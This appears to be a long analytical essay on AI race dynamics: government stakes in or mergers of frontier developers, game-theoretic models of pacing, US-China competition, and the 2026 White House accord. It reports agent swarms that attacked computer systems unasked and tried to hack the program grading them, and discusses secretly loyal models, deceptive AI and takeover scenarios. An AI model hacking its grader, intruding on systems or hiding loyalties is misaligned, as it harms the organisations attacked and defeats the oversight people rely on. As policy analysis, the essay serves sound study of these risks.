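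When developers are nearly level, a 30-day review can erase a company's lead in the market. If the leader is one month ahead and waits for the review, a rival that skips it can release an equally good model on the same day. The leader keeps its advantage in research, because it can use the model internally during the review. A compulsory review for all developers would keep the companies in the same order, so a leader might prefer it to a voluntary one.

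Soon afterwards the government temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 because officials believed someone had found a way around its safeguards. Amazon's cloud business had reportedly warned them. Anthropic said the problem was limited and didn't justify such broad restrictions. Cloud companies, intelligence agencies and the White House seem to have improvised the decision. The Cairo Review predicts that such disputes will lead to more formal powers over release, because they expose the lack of any agreed procedure.

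It also names four developments that could push the United States towards direct control: a model with clearly dangerous abilities, a major training run that officials discover too late, military dependence on frontier models, and a Chinese breakthrough. When several developers are nearly level, the military depends less on any one company, but officials have more training runs to watch. A close race with China also makes a sudden Chinese lead more likely.

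### A public stake in every company

The government could also own part of each leading developer. On June 2 Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill for a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. The companies would pay in shares, which would go into a public fund (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Americans would receive dividends, and the public would have votes and seats on the boards.

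Three days later, Trump said that the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*, cites a report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had first suggested the idea to Trump in early 2025, and that recent talks were about companies voluntarily handing over shares. By the Cato Institute's count, the Trump administration already held stakes in about 20 companies, including the chipmaker Intel.

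These proposals avoid having to choose a champion. In theory, they could also weaken the race. A government that owned half of every leading developer would gain nothing when one took customers from another, and it would share the losses from a catastrophe at any of them. Sanders wants the government to use its votes to block harmful decisions, but a passive stake like the one Trump described would leave managers with the same reasons to hurry. A government that had promised dividends to voters might push for faster growth.

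David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objected that nationalisation would speed up the merging of corporate and government power. He warned that a government-run AI could rewrite history, watch citizens and make benefits depend on approved behaviour. This danger is greatest with a single state project, because people would have no other system to turn to. Minority stakes in several competing companies are less dangerous, but Sanders's bill would give those companies the same powerful shareholder.

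The free-market R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) rejects equity stakes as well as outright ownership. It argues that officials would end up choosing which companies and technical approaches deserve support, which would weaken competition and innovation. It prefers broad taxes and general regulation. The argument is strongest when there is real competition, as there is among several closely matched developers. It won't persuade people who think that competition is what makes AI dangerous, since they would welcome some loss of speed.

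### What would a purchase cost?

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders propose that the government take the two companies into full public ownership if investors abandon them. National laboratories would develop the models, and public utilities would run the data centres. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already have public AI labs.

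They expect trouble partly because the developers are nearly level. They regard the best models as close to commodities, which keeps prices low, while each model loses its value within months and Chinese developers give away similar ones. A company that stays level with its rivals may therefore never earn back what it spends. OpenAI's internal documents projected total losses of $44 billion from 2023 to 2029, according to Lichtenberg. If a price war led to a collapse, the state could become an owner without having planned a national AI project.

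A rescue would cost the state little, but it might not preserve what makes the companies valuable. Schneier and Sanders would align pay with the civil service and accept that some employees would leave. Those employees could join any strong private developers that survived.

Buying the companies while investors still believed in them would cost far more. Schneier and Sanders recall talk of trillion-dollar valuations when OpenAI and Anthropic filed to go public in June 2026. Half of a company worth $1 trillion would cost $500 billion, two and a half times the $200 billion they cite for federal research and development.

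Buying half would probably raise the price further, whereas a credible threat of seizure would lower it. A government that wanted control of the frontier would also have to pay for OpenAI and Google's AI business, since buying one of three level companies would leave it with two strong private competitors. In *AI 2027*, token payments remove this problem. In a market with several successful companies, the government would need cheaper tools, such as testing rules, procurement bans and control over release.

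Those tools can be very cheap. Anthropic's $200 million contract was worth less than half a percent of the $47 billion in annualised revenue that Lichtenberg reports for May, so the Pentagon had little hold over Anthropic as a customer. The ban was a much bigger threat because it discouraged other Pentagon contractors from using Claude.

### China's hold over its own developers

In *AI 2027*, the Chinese government consolidates AI research before the American government does. In mid-2026 it begins to nationalise the research, first by making companies share information and then by merging the best researchers into a collective led by DeepCent. A year later, the collective uses almost all of China's AI computing power, and this pooling of chips is China's only advantage in the story.

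The Cairo Review finds a quick takeover less likely in reality, because the Chinese state already has so much influence over developers. Officials can review a company's data and security practices, require it to register models, decide who gets state-funded computing power, steer government contracts and give informal instructions. China's developers also depend on private investment, ambitious engineers and links with researchers abroad. A seizure could damage all three, and a nationalised lab could lose the people who know how to use its chips.

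Beijing might go further if a company became indispensable but resisted instructions, if a model caused a major political or safety incident, or if war over Taiwan seemed close. According to the Cairo Review, the most important trigger may be evidence that American developers had crossed a dangerous threshold while China still relied on private companies with different priorities. Even then, it predicts that Beijing would tighten licensing and mandate government access before taking formal ownership.

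Each government can mistake the other's controls on AI developers for a secret national project. Chinese analysts already point to the Pentagon's fight with Anthropic as proof that Washington won't let a company's principles limit military use. Many American analysts treat Chinese developers as part of the state, although The Cairo Review reports no evidence that they are deeply involved in China's military industry. If the two countries are only months apart in AI development, either could merge its developers because it wrongly believes the other already has.

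## Is one merged project safer than several competing ones?

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) is the most detailed comparison of a single merged project with several competing ones. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, calls the answer very unclear. Its best guess is that a single project would be worse, because it would concentrate too much power.

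Whether a merger is safer depends partly on how likely misaligned AI is to cause a catastrophe, a risk Forethought's researchers put below 10%. Suppose a merger cut the chance of AI takeover by a fifth but raised the chance that people seize power with AI from 3% to 6%. If the takeover risk started at 10%, the merger would lower it by two percentage points, which is less than the three points it added to the other risk. If the takeover risk started at 50%, the merger would lower it by ten points. Someone pessimistic about alignment could therefore accept everything Forethought says about power and still favour a merger.

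### Race pressure at home

A company that pauses alone falls behind its rivals, which weakens any promise to pause. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, cites a version of Anthropic's safety policy that let the company lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it. A merged project could set one threshold for stopping, and no domestic rival would gain when it stopped. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on merging the developers but considers this a key advantage of a merger.

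Gan's model of level developers gives a rough estimate of how much merging would reduce the pressure to race. With three American companies and one Chinese company, all level, each would accept a month's delay only if it cut total hazard by at least 10.6 percentage points. If the American companies merged, that threshold would fall to 5.0 points. If there were also no Chinese company, it would fall to 0.25. By this measure, one level rival abroad preserves almost half the pressure. The calculation doesn't include the merged project's larger supply of chips.

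Forethought suspects that merging a country's AI projects would reduce domestic racing less than it seems. Teams inside one project can still race each other, and regulation could slow several companies without merging them. Competing companies also scrutinise their rivals' models and publish safety research to look responsible, and a merger would remove these benefits. This argument depends on governments being able to regulate well, which Forethought admits is hard in such a new field.

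### Security against theft

When several companies are level, a thief needs to steal the weights of only one. If each of three companies independently has a 10% chance of losing its weights in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 27%. A merged project would reduce the risk of theft as long as its own chance of losing its weights stayed below 27%.

A merged project would have fewer security systems to defend, a larger budget and closer help from intelligence agencies. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report that found that companies may be unable to stop a determined state without government assistance. But the government could give that assistance to three companies, or require them to meet the same standard.

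A merged project would also attract more serious attacks, and earlier. Some security weaknesses grow with the number of employees and buildings, so a large enough project could have more of them than the companies it replaced. Forethought expects a merger to protect model weights better against less capable thieves than against China, which has the skill to steal them and would try harder. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, point out that even the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb in secret, leaked key information to the Soviet Union. They add that strict security tends to put everything in one place, where a single military attack could destroy it.

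### Computing power for safety work

Suppose three evenly matched companies each use half of their chips for capability research, 5% for safety research and the rest for customers, as in Gan's baseline. A merged project could advance as fast as one of those companies with only a third of the combined capability research chips. Moving the other two-thirds to safety research would raise safety's share of all chips from 5% to about 38%. The project could also avoid repeating experiments that the companies now hide from one another.

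The merged project's leaders wouldn't have to make that choice. If they kept all the research chips on capabilities, research would go about 73% faster on Gan's assumptions. Forethought notes that this could still help safety, because a country with a longer lead has more time to pause later, when AI is about to surpass people. But politicians who had justified the project as a way to beat China would find it hard to order that pause. Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could also cancel out the gain in speed, which people who think AI is advancing too fast might count as a benefit.

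A merged project's extra chips are of limited use if everyone in it works on the wrong idea. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a separate team for each approach to safety, because nobody knows which will work. Competing companies provide some of this variety without anyone planning it.

### How could a small group seize power?

People who seize power normally need soldiers, police and officials to cooperate. AI systems that could do those jobs would remove this check. Even before then, a small group with sole access to the best systems for hacking, planning and persuasion could have a large advantage over everyone else.

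Forethought describes two dangers that a merger would increase. The people who run the project could keep its most advanced systems for themselves. Someone could also train a model with a *secret loyalty*, meaning that it appeared to serve the public but served one person or group. If the army and the civil service then adopted the model, that person or group could control both.

Suppose the chief executive of one of three level companies tried to use its AI to seize power. If the company kept its best model off the market, it would lose customers, and other companies, courts and the army could use models nearly as good to detect and resist the plot. If the model were sold but secretly loyal to the executive, only the institutions that used it would be affected, and rivals would have experts who could discover the loyalty and a commercial reason to expose it. A merged project, by contrast,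 would have no competitor to take its customers, and few outsiders would understand its models well enough to check them.

Several companies offer less protection against a head of state, who can approach each of them in turn. If each of three companies has an independent 20% chance of agreeing to help, there is less than a 1% chance that all three agree, but a 49% chance that at least one does. Which figure matters depends on whether the companies that refuse can stop the one that agrees. They have a reasonable chance if their models are equally capable, they still control their chips, and they know what is happening. If a single project also has a 20% chance of agreeing, help is less likely than with three companies, but if the project does agree, no developer of similar strength remains to oppose it.

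The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows both a drawback and a benefit of having several developers. When Anthropic refused, officials could still turn to other suppliers, but the public learned of the refusal and judges reviewed the dispute. Inside a classified national project, the same refusal might have stayed secret.

The protection fails if all the developers serve one government. Forethought observes that the president has limited time, so fewer projects would mean closer ties between each project and the White House. But three companies may be independent in name only if they all depend on defence contracts, have officials in their offices and have the government as a large shareholder.

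It also fails if one developer suddenly pulls ahead. Even a one-month lead can become a large gap in ability by the end of takeoff. A few people inside the leading company could then have sole access to a far stronger system for weeks, while everyone outside still believed the companies were level.

To prevent this, Forethought suggests outside oversight of how the leader trains and uses its models, and cheap public access to models close to its best. The leader could also be required to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the *effective compute* of its best one. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimated that it was growing more than tenfold a year. At that pace, the rule would allow a lead of most of a year. It would have no effect on developers within three months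 of one another unless progress became several times faster. Each sale would also create another copy of the weights that could be stolen.

Some checks could limit a merged project's power. Many companies could adapt its models and compete to sell them, and the law could stop it from lobbying politicians or investing in the media. Forethought considers such rules less reliable than competition, because officials could drop them once the project was powerful. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* adds that people would fight fiercely to lead such a powerful organisation, and that ruthless people would often win. The essay is connected with the Foresight Institute, which funds technology for decentralised AI.

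A coup could also lead to an AI takeover. Plotters who replace soldiers and officials with AI have to trust it, because they can't let many people supervise it without revealing the plot. A misaligned system could cooperate until the plotters had removed everyone able to stop it. A merged project that makes coups easier could therefore make AI takeover easier too, which weakens the idea that merging reduces one risk while raising the other.

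### The cost of a single mistake

Three competing companies would make three risky attempts to build a much more capable system, while a merged project might make only one. If a single failure would be irreversible, fewer attempts are better. But if the merged project fails, no other developer will have a comparable system to counter the failed one.

*Multipolar AI is Underrated* emphasises that second problem. It argues that a deceptive AI could fool one organisation more easily than a whole industry and its users, because one organisation would do less *red-teaming* (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave). It also lists the dangers of having many developers, including the spread of tools for biological attacks and cyberattacks, repeated attempts at takeover, and races that nobody can leave. It concludes only that several projects might be the lesser evil. This depends on people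 developing defences and institutions that can contain those dangers, and much of the technology it proposes is still at an early stage.

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes checks for a single project to replace those that rivals would otherwise provide. Any technician could halt a training run by contacting one designated colleague, who would stay away from the model so that it couldn't manipulate them. The technician might have to justify the halt in writing within an hour, and a longer pause would need approval from more senior people. Before training a model, using it internally or giving it more access, the technical team would present a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the next step is safe. A supermajority of a board of civilian experts would have to accept the case.

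The project would also have an internal audit team, a separate team to estimate the current risk, and a way for employees to dissent anonymously. One office would track foreign AI and plan for crises, and another would develop ways to check compliance with treaties. The project would limit how much AI could speed up its research. If research went 30 times faster, people might need to do at least 30 times as much reviewing to keep up.

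Nobody can yet write a full safety case for a model far more capable than today's. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that following the rules would therefore probably delay AGI. A government that had merged its developers to win a race would be under pressure to relax the rules.

The design also does little to prevent misuse by the people in charge. The board would judge whether a model was technically safe but would have no say over how leaders used it strategically. A president could turn a perfectly obedient system against political opponents without breaking any of the board's rules. Hastings-Woodhouse limits the board's authority partly to stop it from becoming too powerful, and leaves most questions about concentrated power for other work. The project would prepare for an internal coup, perhaps with an emergency shutdown or military intervention, but the military might not help if the commander-in-chief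 led the coup.

### Would a merger move the race abroad?

Katzke and Futerman argue that a national project to build superintelligence would defeat its own purpose. They start from two assumptions that people use to justify such a project. The first is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and the second is that governments understand this and care most about survival. An American project would then threaten China's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, so China would have good reason to steal from the project or attack it. The United States would gain no lead if the theft succeeded, and if it failed, China might strike data centres or chip factories before the project was complete.

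Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid that danger. China might not understand what superintelligence means, but then there would be no race to win. The United States might hide the project, which would be hard given the buildings, electricity and staff it would need. Or China might hold off because it thought it could win, but that would require a race so close that nobody had time for safety.

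Merging a country's AI projects might give it a long enough lead to take time for safety work, but that lead might also frighten a rival country into attacking. If the two countries are nearly level, an attack is less likely, but both are under pressure to move quickly.

The evidence that a rival would attack is limited. Katzke and Futerman cite a wargame in which the countries that had fallen behind regularly resorted to force, but players in a game don't risk a real war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. It adds that states might still act hastily in a crisis if they wrongly feared a first strike.

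Katzke and Futerman call the situation a *trust dilemma*, in which each side wants to hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table appears to reverse these last two numbers, which would contradict their explanation.) If the rival holds back with probability p, the expected payoff is 10p for holding back and 1 + p for racing, so holding back is better whenever p is above 1/9.

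In a less encouraging example from *The Manhattan Trap*, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it goes ahead. It would prefer restraint only if it were more than 90% sure that China was holding back too. The case for mutual restraint is therefore much weaker for officials who expect to control what they build.

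A merger could also start a new race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* finds that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If China responded to an American merger with a more efficiently organised one of its own, the American lead could shrink. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, several Manhattan Project scientists later believed that wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress had made them less cautious. For that reason, the office that tracks foreign AI would be separate from the teams building AI, since those teams could gain from exaggerating the threat.

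### An early merger or a late one?

Some people want an early merger because they think the government will eventually force one. Forethought agrees that work on a good version should start soon if that is true, but doesn't think a merger is inevitable. Rising training costs will probably reduce the number of developers, but there is room for at least two if revenue is more than double the cost of training. Governments can also get much of the control they want through contracts.

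An early merger would give staff time to practise emergency pauses and the board time to learn how to judge safety cases. It would also disrupt research while people still do much of it, and give other countries longer to respond. A bad structure might also be hard to change later.

A late merger could draw on better evidence about the dangers, but it would inherit whichever system was ahead. If that system were secretly misaligned, the government would be giving it the other developers' chips. When developers are level, officials can choose between several systems, as the President does in Veld's scenario. But they might have only weeks to choose, and the new project would probably keep the working habits of the company they picked.

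### Options between one project and many

Forethought thinks the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. Several proposals are meant to provide some of the benefits of a merger without creating a single centre of power.

A government could license a few developers and require each to get approval from a central body before training a significantly more capable model. The body could impose the same pause on all of them, and three companies are easier to protect from spies than twenty. The companies would keep their own staff and models, which would preserve some protection against a coup, though less if officials used licences to reward obedience.

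In another of Forethought's proposals, a central project would do only the first stage of training and the safety tests. It would share models close to its best with private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell them. This would pool an expensive stage of development, but the people running the central project would still see the strongest models first. A secret loyalty in the shared models could also survive later training and end up in every company's products.

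Developers could also stay independent and share only their safety research. Nearly level companies would lose little by doing this, as long as the findings don't also make models more capable. Sharing would reduce duplicated work but not slow the race, and it could lead every company to rely on the same flawed method.

A public project alongside the private companies would give the government its own experts, so it wouldn't have to rely on what the companies told it. If the project also tried to build the strongest model, it would become another competitor. With enough state-owned chips, it could pull ahead of the companies and become the single dominant project that this arrangement was meant to avoid.

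Several governments could instead build AGI together. Forethought explores this idea in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), but describes most of the work as unfinished and doesn't plan to continue it. One model it discusses is Intelsat, which countries founded in 1964 to run communications satellites together. Following that model would mean treating AGI as commercial infrastructure and not as a weapon. A joint project that included China could remove much of the reason for an attack. A coalition of American allies would be easier to form, but it could look to China much like the national project that Katzke and Futerman warn about.

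## Can closely matched developers and states agree to slow down?

*Pacing* means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Every developer might prefer a slower race and still refuse to slow down first. In most models of AI races, each company chooses its speed or its precautions once and can't react to its rivals. But real companies watch one another for years, so each could stay slow for as long as the others do.

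The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, examine when such conditional restraint could slow two profit-seeking companies without any government rule.

### When does waiting together pay?

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each company chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. Safety research and public institutions improve at a fixed speed g, which is slower than AI can advance at full speed. Together they set a safe limit on capability. There is no danger while the more advanced company stays at or below that limit. Once it exceeds the limit, both companies face a risk of disaster, which may grow the further the company goes past it. A disaster would permanently end both companies' profits.

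A company's profit rises at rate a with its own progress and falls at rate b with its rival's. Because a is larger than b, both companies' profits grow at rate a − b when they advance together.

Suppose the companies start level, exactly at the safe limit, and discount future profits at rate r. If they pace, they advance together at speed g and avoid the hazard. Relative to its current profit, each company is then worth

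1 / (r − g(a − b)).

If they race, their profits grow faster but they face an effective hazard h, the constant hazard that would do as much damage to the value of racing as the real, changing one. Each is then worth

1 / (r − (a − b) + h).

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if

h ≥ (1 − g)(a − b).

The right-hand side is the profit growth that the companies give up by pacing. For example, if a = 2, b = 1, r = 3 and g = 1/2, the hazard must be at least 0.5. At a hazard of 0.9, pacing is worth 1/2.5 = 0.400 and racing is worth 1/2.9 = 0.345. Both companies would be about 16% better off pacing.

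Even so, they might race. A company that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up its own growth and gets nothing in return from the rival. Its sacrifice is (1 − g)a, which is 1 in the example. Fudenberg and Koh therefore find three ranges:

| Hazard in the example | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| From 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing, depending on what each company expects of the other |
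| Above 1 | Pacing, but not permanent racing |

If the hazard is above 1, a company with a lead would gain by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never slowed down.

These numbers only illustrate the formula, but the condition can be hard to meet in a fast-growing industry. Suppose racing would multiply both companies' profits by 2.7 a year (a continuous growth rate of 100%), and safety advances half as fast as AI could. Pacing then pays only if racing carries a hazard of at least 0.5 a year, or about a 39% chance of disaster within a year. If safety advances 90% as fast, a chance of about 10% is enough. Spending on safety research can therefore make an agreement easier to reach, because the companies give up less growth. The required hazard could also be lower if the companies cared about harm to other people, since the model counts only their own lost profits.

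Closely matched companies can both pause until safety catches up if they are only slightly above the safe limit. If they are far above it, they keep racing, because a pause would mean a long wait without growth while dangerous systems already exist. Companies that wait for proof of danger before discussing a pause may therefore no longer want one by the time they have that proof.

### Why a small lead helps and a hidden one hurts

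In this model, only the most advanced system creates danger, so a company that is behind keeps racing even in the cooperative outcome. Racing raises its profits without adding risk, and catching up quickly shortens the leader's wait. The leader slows down until the follower catches up, and then both develop slowly.

Whether the leader accepts this depends on how much it has to lose. The table uses Fudenberg and Koh's formulas and the same example, with a constant hazard of 0.9 above the safe limit. A lead of 0.1 means the follower would need 0.1 units of time at full speed to reach the leader's present capability.

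| Leader's lead | Value of slowing down until the follower catches up, then pacing | Value of racing throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.345 |
| 0.1 | 0.370 | 0.345 |
| 0.2 | 0.353 | 0.345 |
| 0.3 | 0.344 | 0.345 |
| 0.5 | 0.337 | 0.345 |

The leader prefers to wait if its lead is less than about 0.29, but with a larger lead it keeps racing despite the danger. This is a clear argument that near-equality can make the world safer, because a company that is barely ahead gives up little by letting its rival catch up.

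The leader must also believe that the rival will stop once they are level. If the leader in the second row waits and both companies then race anyway, waiting is worth only 0.340, slightly less than racing from the start. So a leader that is only slightly ahead gives up little by pausing, but offering to pause is still risky because the rival may keep racing.

Assuming that followers are harmless also favours cooperation. But in Gan's model, every developer's research adds to the danger. A follower that catches up by skipping precautions could cause a catastrophe before the pause begins.

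Secrecy can also undermine a pact. If a company's progress becomes visible only when it releases a model, some time after developing it, the company can promise to pace, race in secret until the release, and enter the open race with a lead. In the example, cheating is worth 0.345 if the rival notices immediately, 0.382 if it notices after 0.3 units of time, and 0.410 after one unit. Keeping the promise is worth 0.400, so the pact fails if cheating can stay hidden for longer than about 0.61 units. No pact holds at hazards below 0.5, even if the rival notices cheating immediately. At hazards of 1 or more, a pact can hold however long cheating stays hidden.

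Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies could benefit from revealing their internal progress, perhaps through outside evaluators who work inside them. Armstrong and colleagues found that such knowledge can make a race more dangerous. The results differ because teams in Armstrong's model choose their precautions once, so learning that a rival is close only leads them to take more risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can respond to a rival's move, so they can punish cheating and thereby deter it. Disclosure is more likely to help if companies first agree on what they will do with the information.

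### What can one developer achieve alone?

If only one of three developers slows down, it seems unlikely to help much. In the baseline of Gan's model, three evenly matched developers each use 50% of their computing power for capability research, and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. If one cuts its share to almost nothing, the other two cut theirs only to 35%, and the probability falls to 57%. It would fall to 6% if a common rule made all three cut their shares to almost nothing.

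Most of that modest improvement comes from the restrained developer's own systems. If its rivals had stayed at 50%, the probability would still have fallen from 75% to about 61%. The rivals' response accounts for only the remaining four percentage points. They slow down a little because they have one fewer serious competitor, but they still compete with each other.

A milder unilateral cut has the same problem. When one developer limits research to 10% of its computing power, the others reduce theirs to 46% and the risk falls to 68%. If every developer kept to the 10% limit, the risk would fall to 52%. In all the cases Gan calculates, one developer's restraint achieves between 27% and 30% of the risk reduction that a common limit would.

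In Gan's model, developers fix their research shares for the whole takeoff period, so they can't offer to slow down if their rivals do, as the companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model in effect can. The 57% is therefore a reasonable estimate of what restraint achieves when rivals treat it as a withdrawal from the race. Restraint could achieve more if rivals treat it as an invitation to slow down too.

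Open research would change the incentives without any limit on speed. If every developer published each capability finding immediately, all of them would work from one shared frontier, and no company could get ahead by working faster. Each company would also take the whole danger into account, because any research that brought its own arrival forward would make the shared frontier more hazardous. In Gan's model, developers then slow to the pace of the common rule, using an average of 0.06% of their computing power for capability research.

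In practice, publication would fall short of this. A company that published a finding three months late would keep a three-month head start, and one that kept some research private would again have a reason to hurry. Published findings would also reach foreign competitors, which Gan leaves out. The model also omits criminals and terrorists who might use the findings, so it can't be used to judge whether slowing the race would be worth spreading dangerous methods more widely.

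### From a staff letter to a training delay

Support for pacing AI development grew inside frontier AI companies in 2026. In July, 1,386 of their employees signed a statement asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for pacing. The tools mattered because nobody could yet verify that a company had slowed down, and without verification the signatories' employers had good reason to doubt one another.

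In September, Anthropic's chief executive joined those calling for a slowdown, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to and had tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet's computing equipment.

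The essay proposed three steps:

- Each company gives outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's, so that they can check its training methods as well as its finished models.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of unchecked progress, with government help.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

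Anthropic committed to the first step alone. On Fudenberg and Koh's account, that is a sensible place to start because evaluators shorten the time a company can cheat unnoticed. A company also gives up much less by taking this step than by slowing down. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon expressed support for pacing, according to Fudenberg and Koh.

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic went further on November 30 and revealed that it had delayed a training run. It had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's argument that this delay is long when leading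 American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". Amodei added that no incident had prompted the delay.

A six-week delay is significant compared with the gaps between released models. Six weeks of progress at the recent pace is worth about two points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and in October Anthropic was only three points ahead of Google. But the delay may barely slow the field as a whole. In December the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 5 to 7% of its length. That estimate is plausible for a delay to one company's largest training run, since the company's smaller experiments and its rivals' work would continue.

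The delay could matter more as an offer to the other companies. It was an awkward offer, because competitors learned of the delay only after it had begun and had to take Anthropic's word that it was happening. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. That shift is harder to reverse quickly than a delay, and outside evaluators could confirm it.

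In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still regards stopping AI development as neither feasible nor desirable, and instead outlines a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier. The last two come closest to Gan's common rule, but someone would have to decide what to measure, and pretraining loss alone misses large gains from later training.

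The essay also defends Anthropic's "Race to the Top", in which a successful company makes careful practices attractive and its rivals copy them. Amodei concedes that this works best for the leader and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that the company is running two races at once, and that the standards at its "top" are still far too low. The objection is stronger when developers are nearly level, because if a company in joint first or second place can set an example almost as well as the leader, it doesn't need to stay ahead to do so.

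### The White House accord and antitrust law

The industry's main joint commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, does not address the speed of AI development. President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it on September 29, 2026. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord followed a series of safety failures and that Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary.

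The one-page accord calls for four layers of control at each company. Internal systems monitor what the company's models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. A separate internal team checks that those systems work. An independent outside evaluator examines the company, and an independent committee of its board oversees the results. The companies will also meet regularly to agree on standards. The accord sets no penalties and doesn't require anyone to publish an audit, although it allows for later laws.

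Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race, because each company gains as much from speed as it did before. Audits could still reduce the danger by making companies do more safety work. In the model, raising safety research from 5% to 25% of computing power lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%. The probability would fall further if the developers didn't respond by moving computing power from customers to capability research, raising its share from 50% to 75%. With safety research at 25% and a common rule on speed, the probability would be about 4%.

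That calculation assumes the money buys useful safety work, which the accord may not produce. On the day of the signing, Basu notes, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed safety warnings from their own staff. Months later, the company's models started breaking into other organisations' computers. Internal controls achieve little if executives can ignore the findings. The outside evaluator and the board committee could make the findings harder to ignore, depending on whom they report to and what they can stop. Amodei called the accord "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

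Penalties might not have to be large. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a company that can hide its cheating for one unit of time does about 2.5% better than if it had kept its promise. A penalty larger than that gain would remove the temptation if it were certain to be imposed. Detecting the cheating and agreeing that it happened is the hard part.

Companies that wanted to add a limit on the pace of development to the accord would face antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. A joint promise to improve products more slowly could look like an agreement to deprive customers of better ones. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Gan cites a law firm that says even the accord's regular meetings may raise antitrust concerns.

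Antitrust law leaves some room for agreements. The US Department of Justice says in its guidance that it weighs the benefits and harms of qualifying research ventures and standard-setting instead of condemning them automatically, a test known as the *rule of reason*. Gan thinks this supports treating safety standards and limits on research speed differently from agreements on prices or output, but doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless. Companies can also act without an agreement. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing, each company only has to watch the other and respond, and American law generally allows competitors to adapt to one another's public behaviour as long as they don't conspire.

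A statute would remove most of the legal doubt and bind companies that had never promised anything. Some critics think it would mainly protect established companies from newcomers. A speed limit that applied only to models near the frontier would reduce that problem, since smaller companies could still catch up.

### Can the United States and China slow down together?

No American statute can bind Chinese developers, so the two countries face the same problem as rival developers within one country. In September 2026 the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The hotline could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't limit what either country builds. A few days after the agreement, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on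 AI safety* (2026).

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the two countries. If each government cares mostly about its power relative to the other, b is almost as large as a, because one side's gain is nearly the other's loss. If a = 2, b = 1.9 and g = 1/2, pacing together is worthwhile at any hazard above 0.05, since equal progress would have brought neither side much advantage. But permanent racing remains stable up to a hazard of 1. Two bitter rivals could therefore fail to reach an agreement that would require them to give up almost nothing, because each would lose so much by slowing down alone.

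The size of the lead is a second obstacle. Amodei puts American companies at most 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, a larger gap than the one between the leading American companies. A country with such a lead has more to lose by waiting, and the country behind has a strong incentive not to slow down. The American government also restricts exports of advanced chips to preserve the lead, and Amodei wants it to keep doing so while it seeks an agreement. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and he supports further controls on chips.

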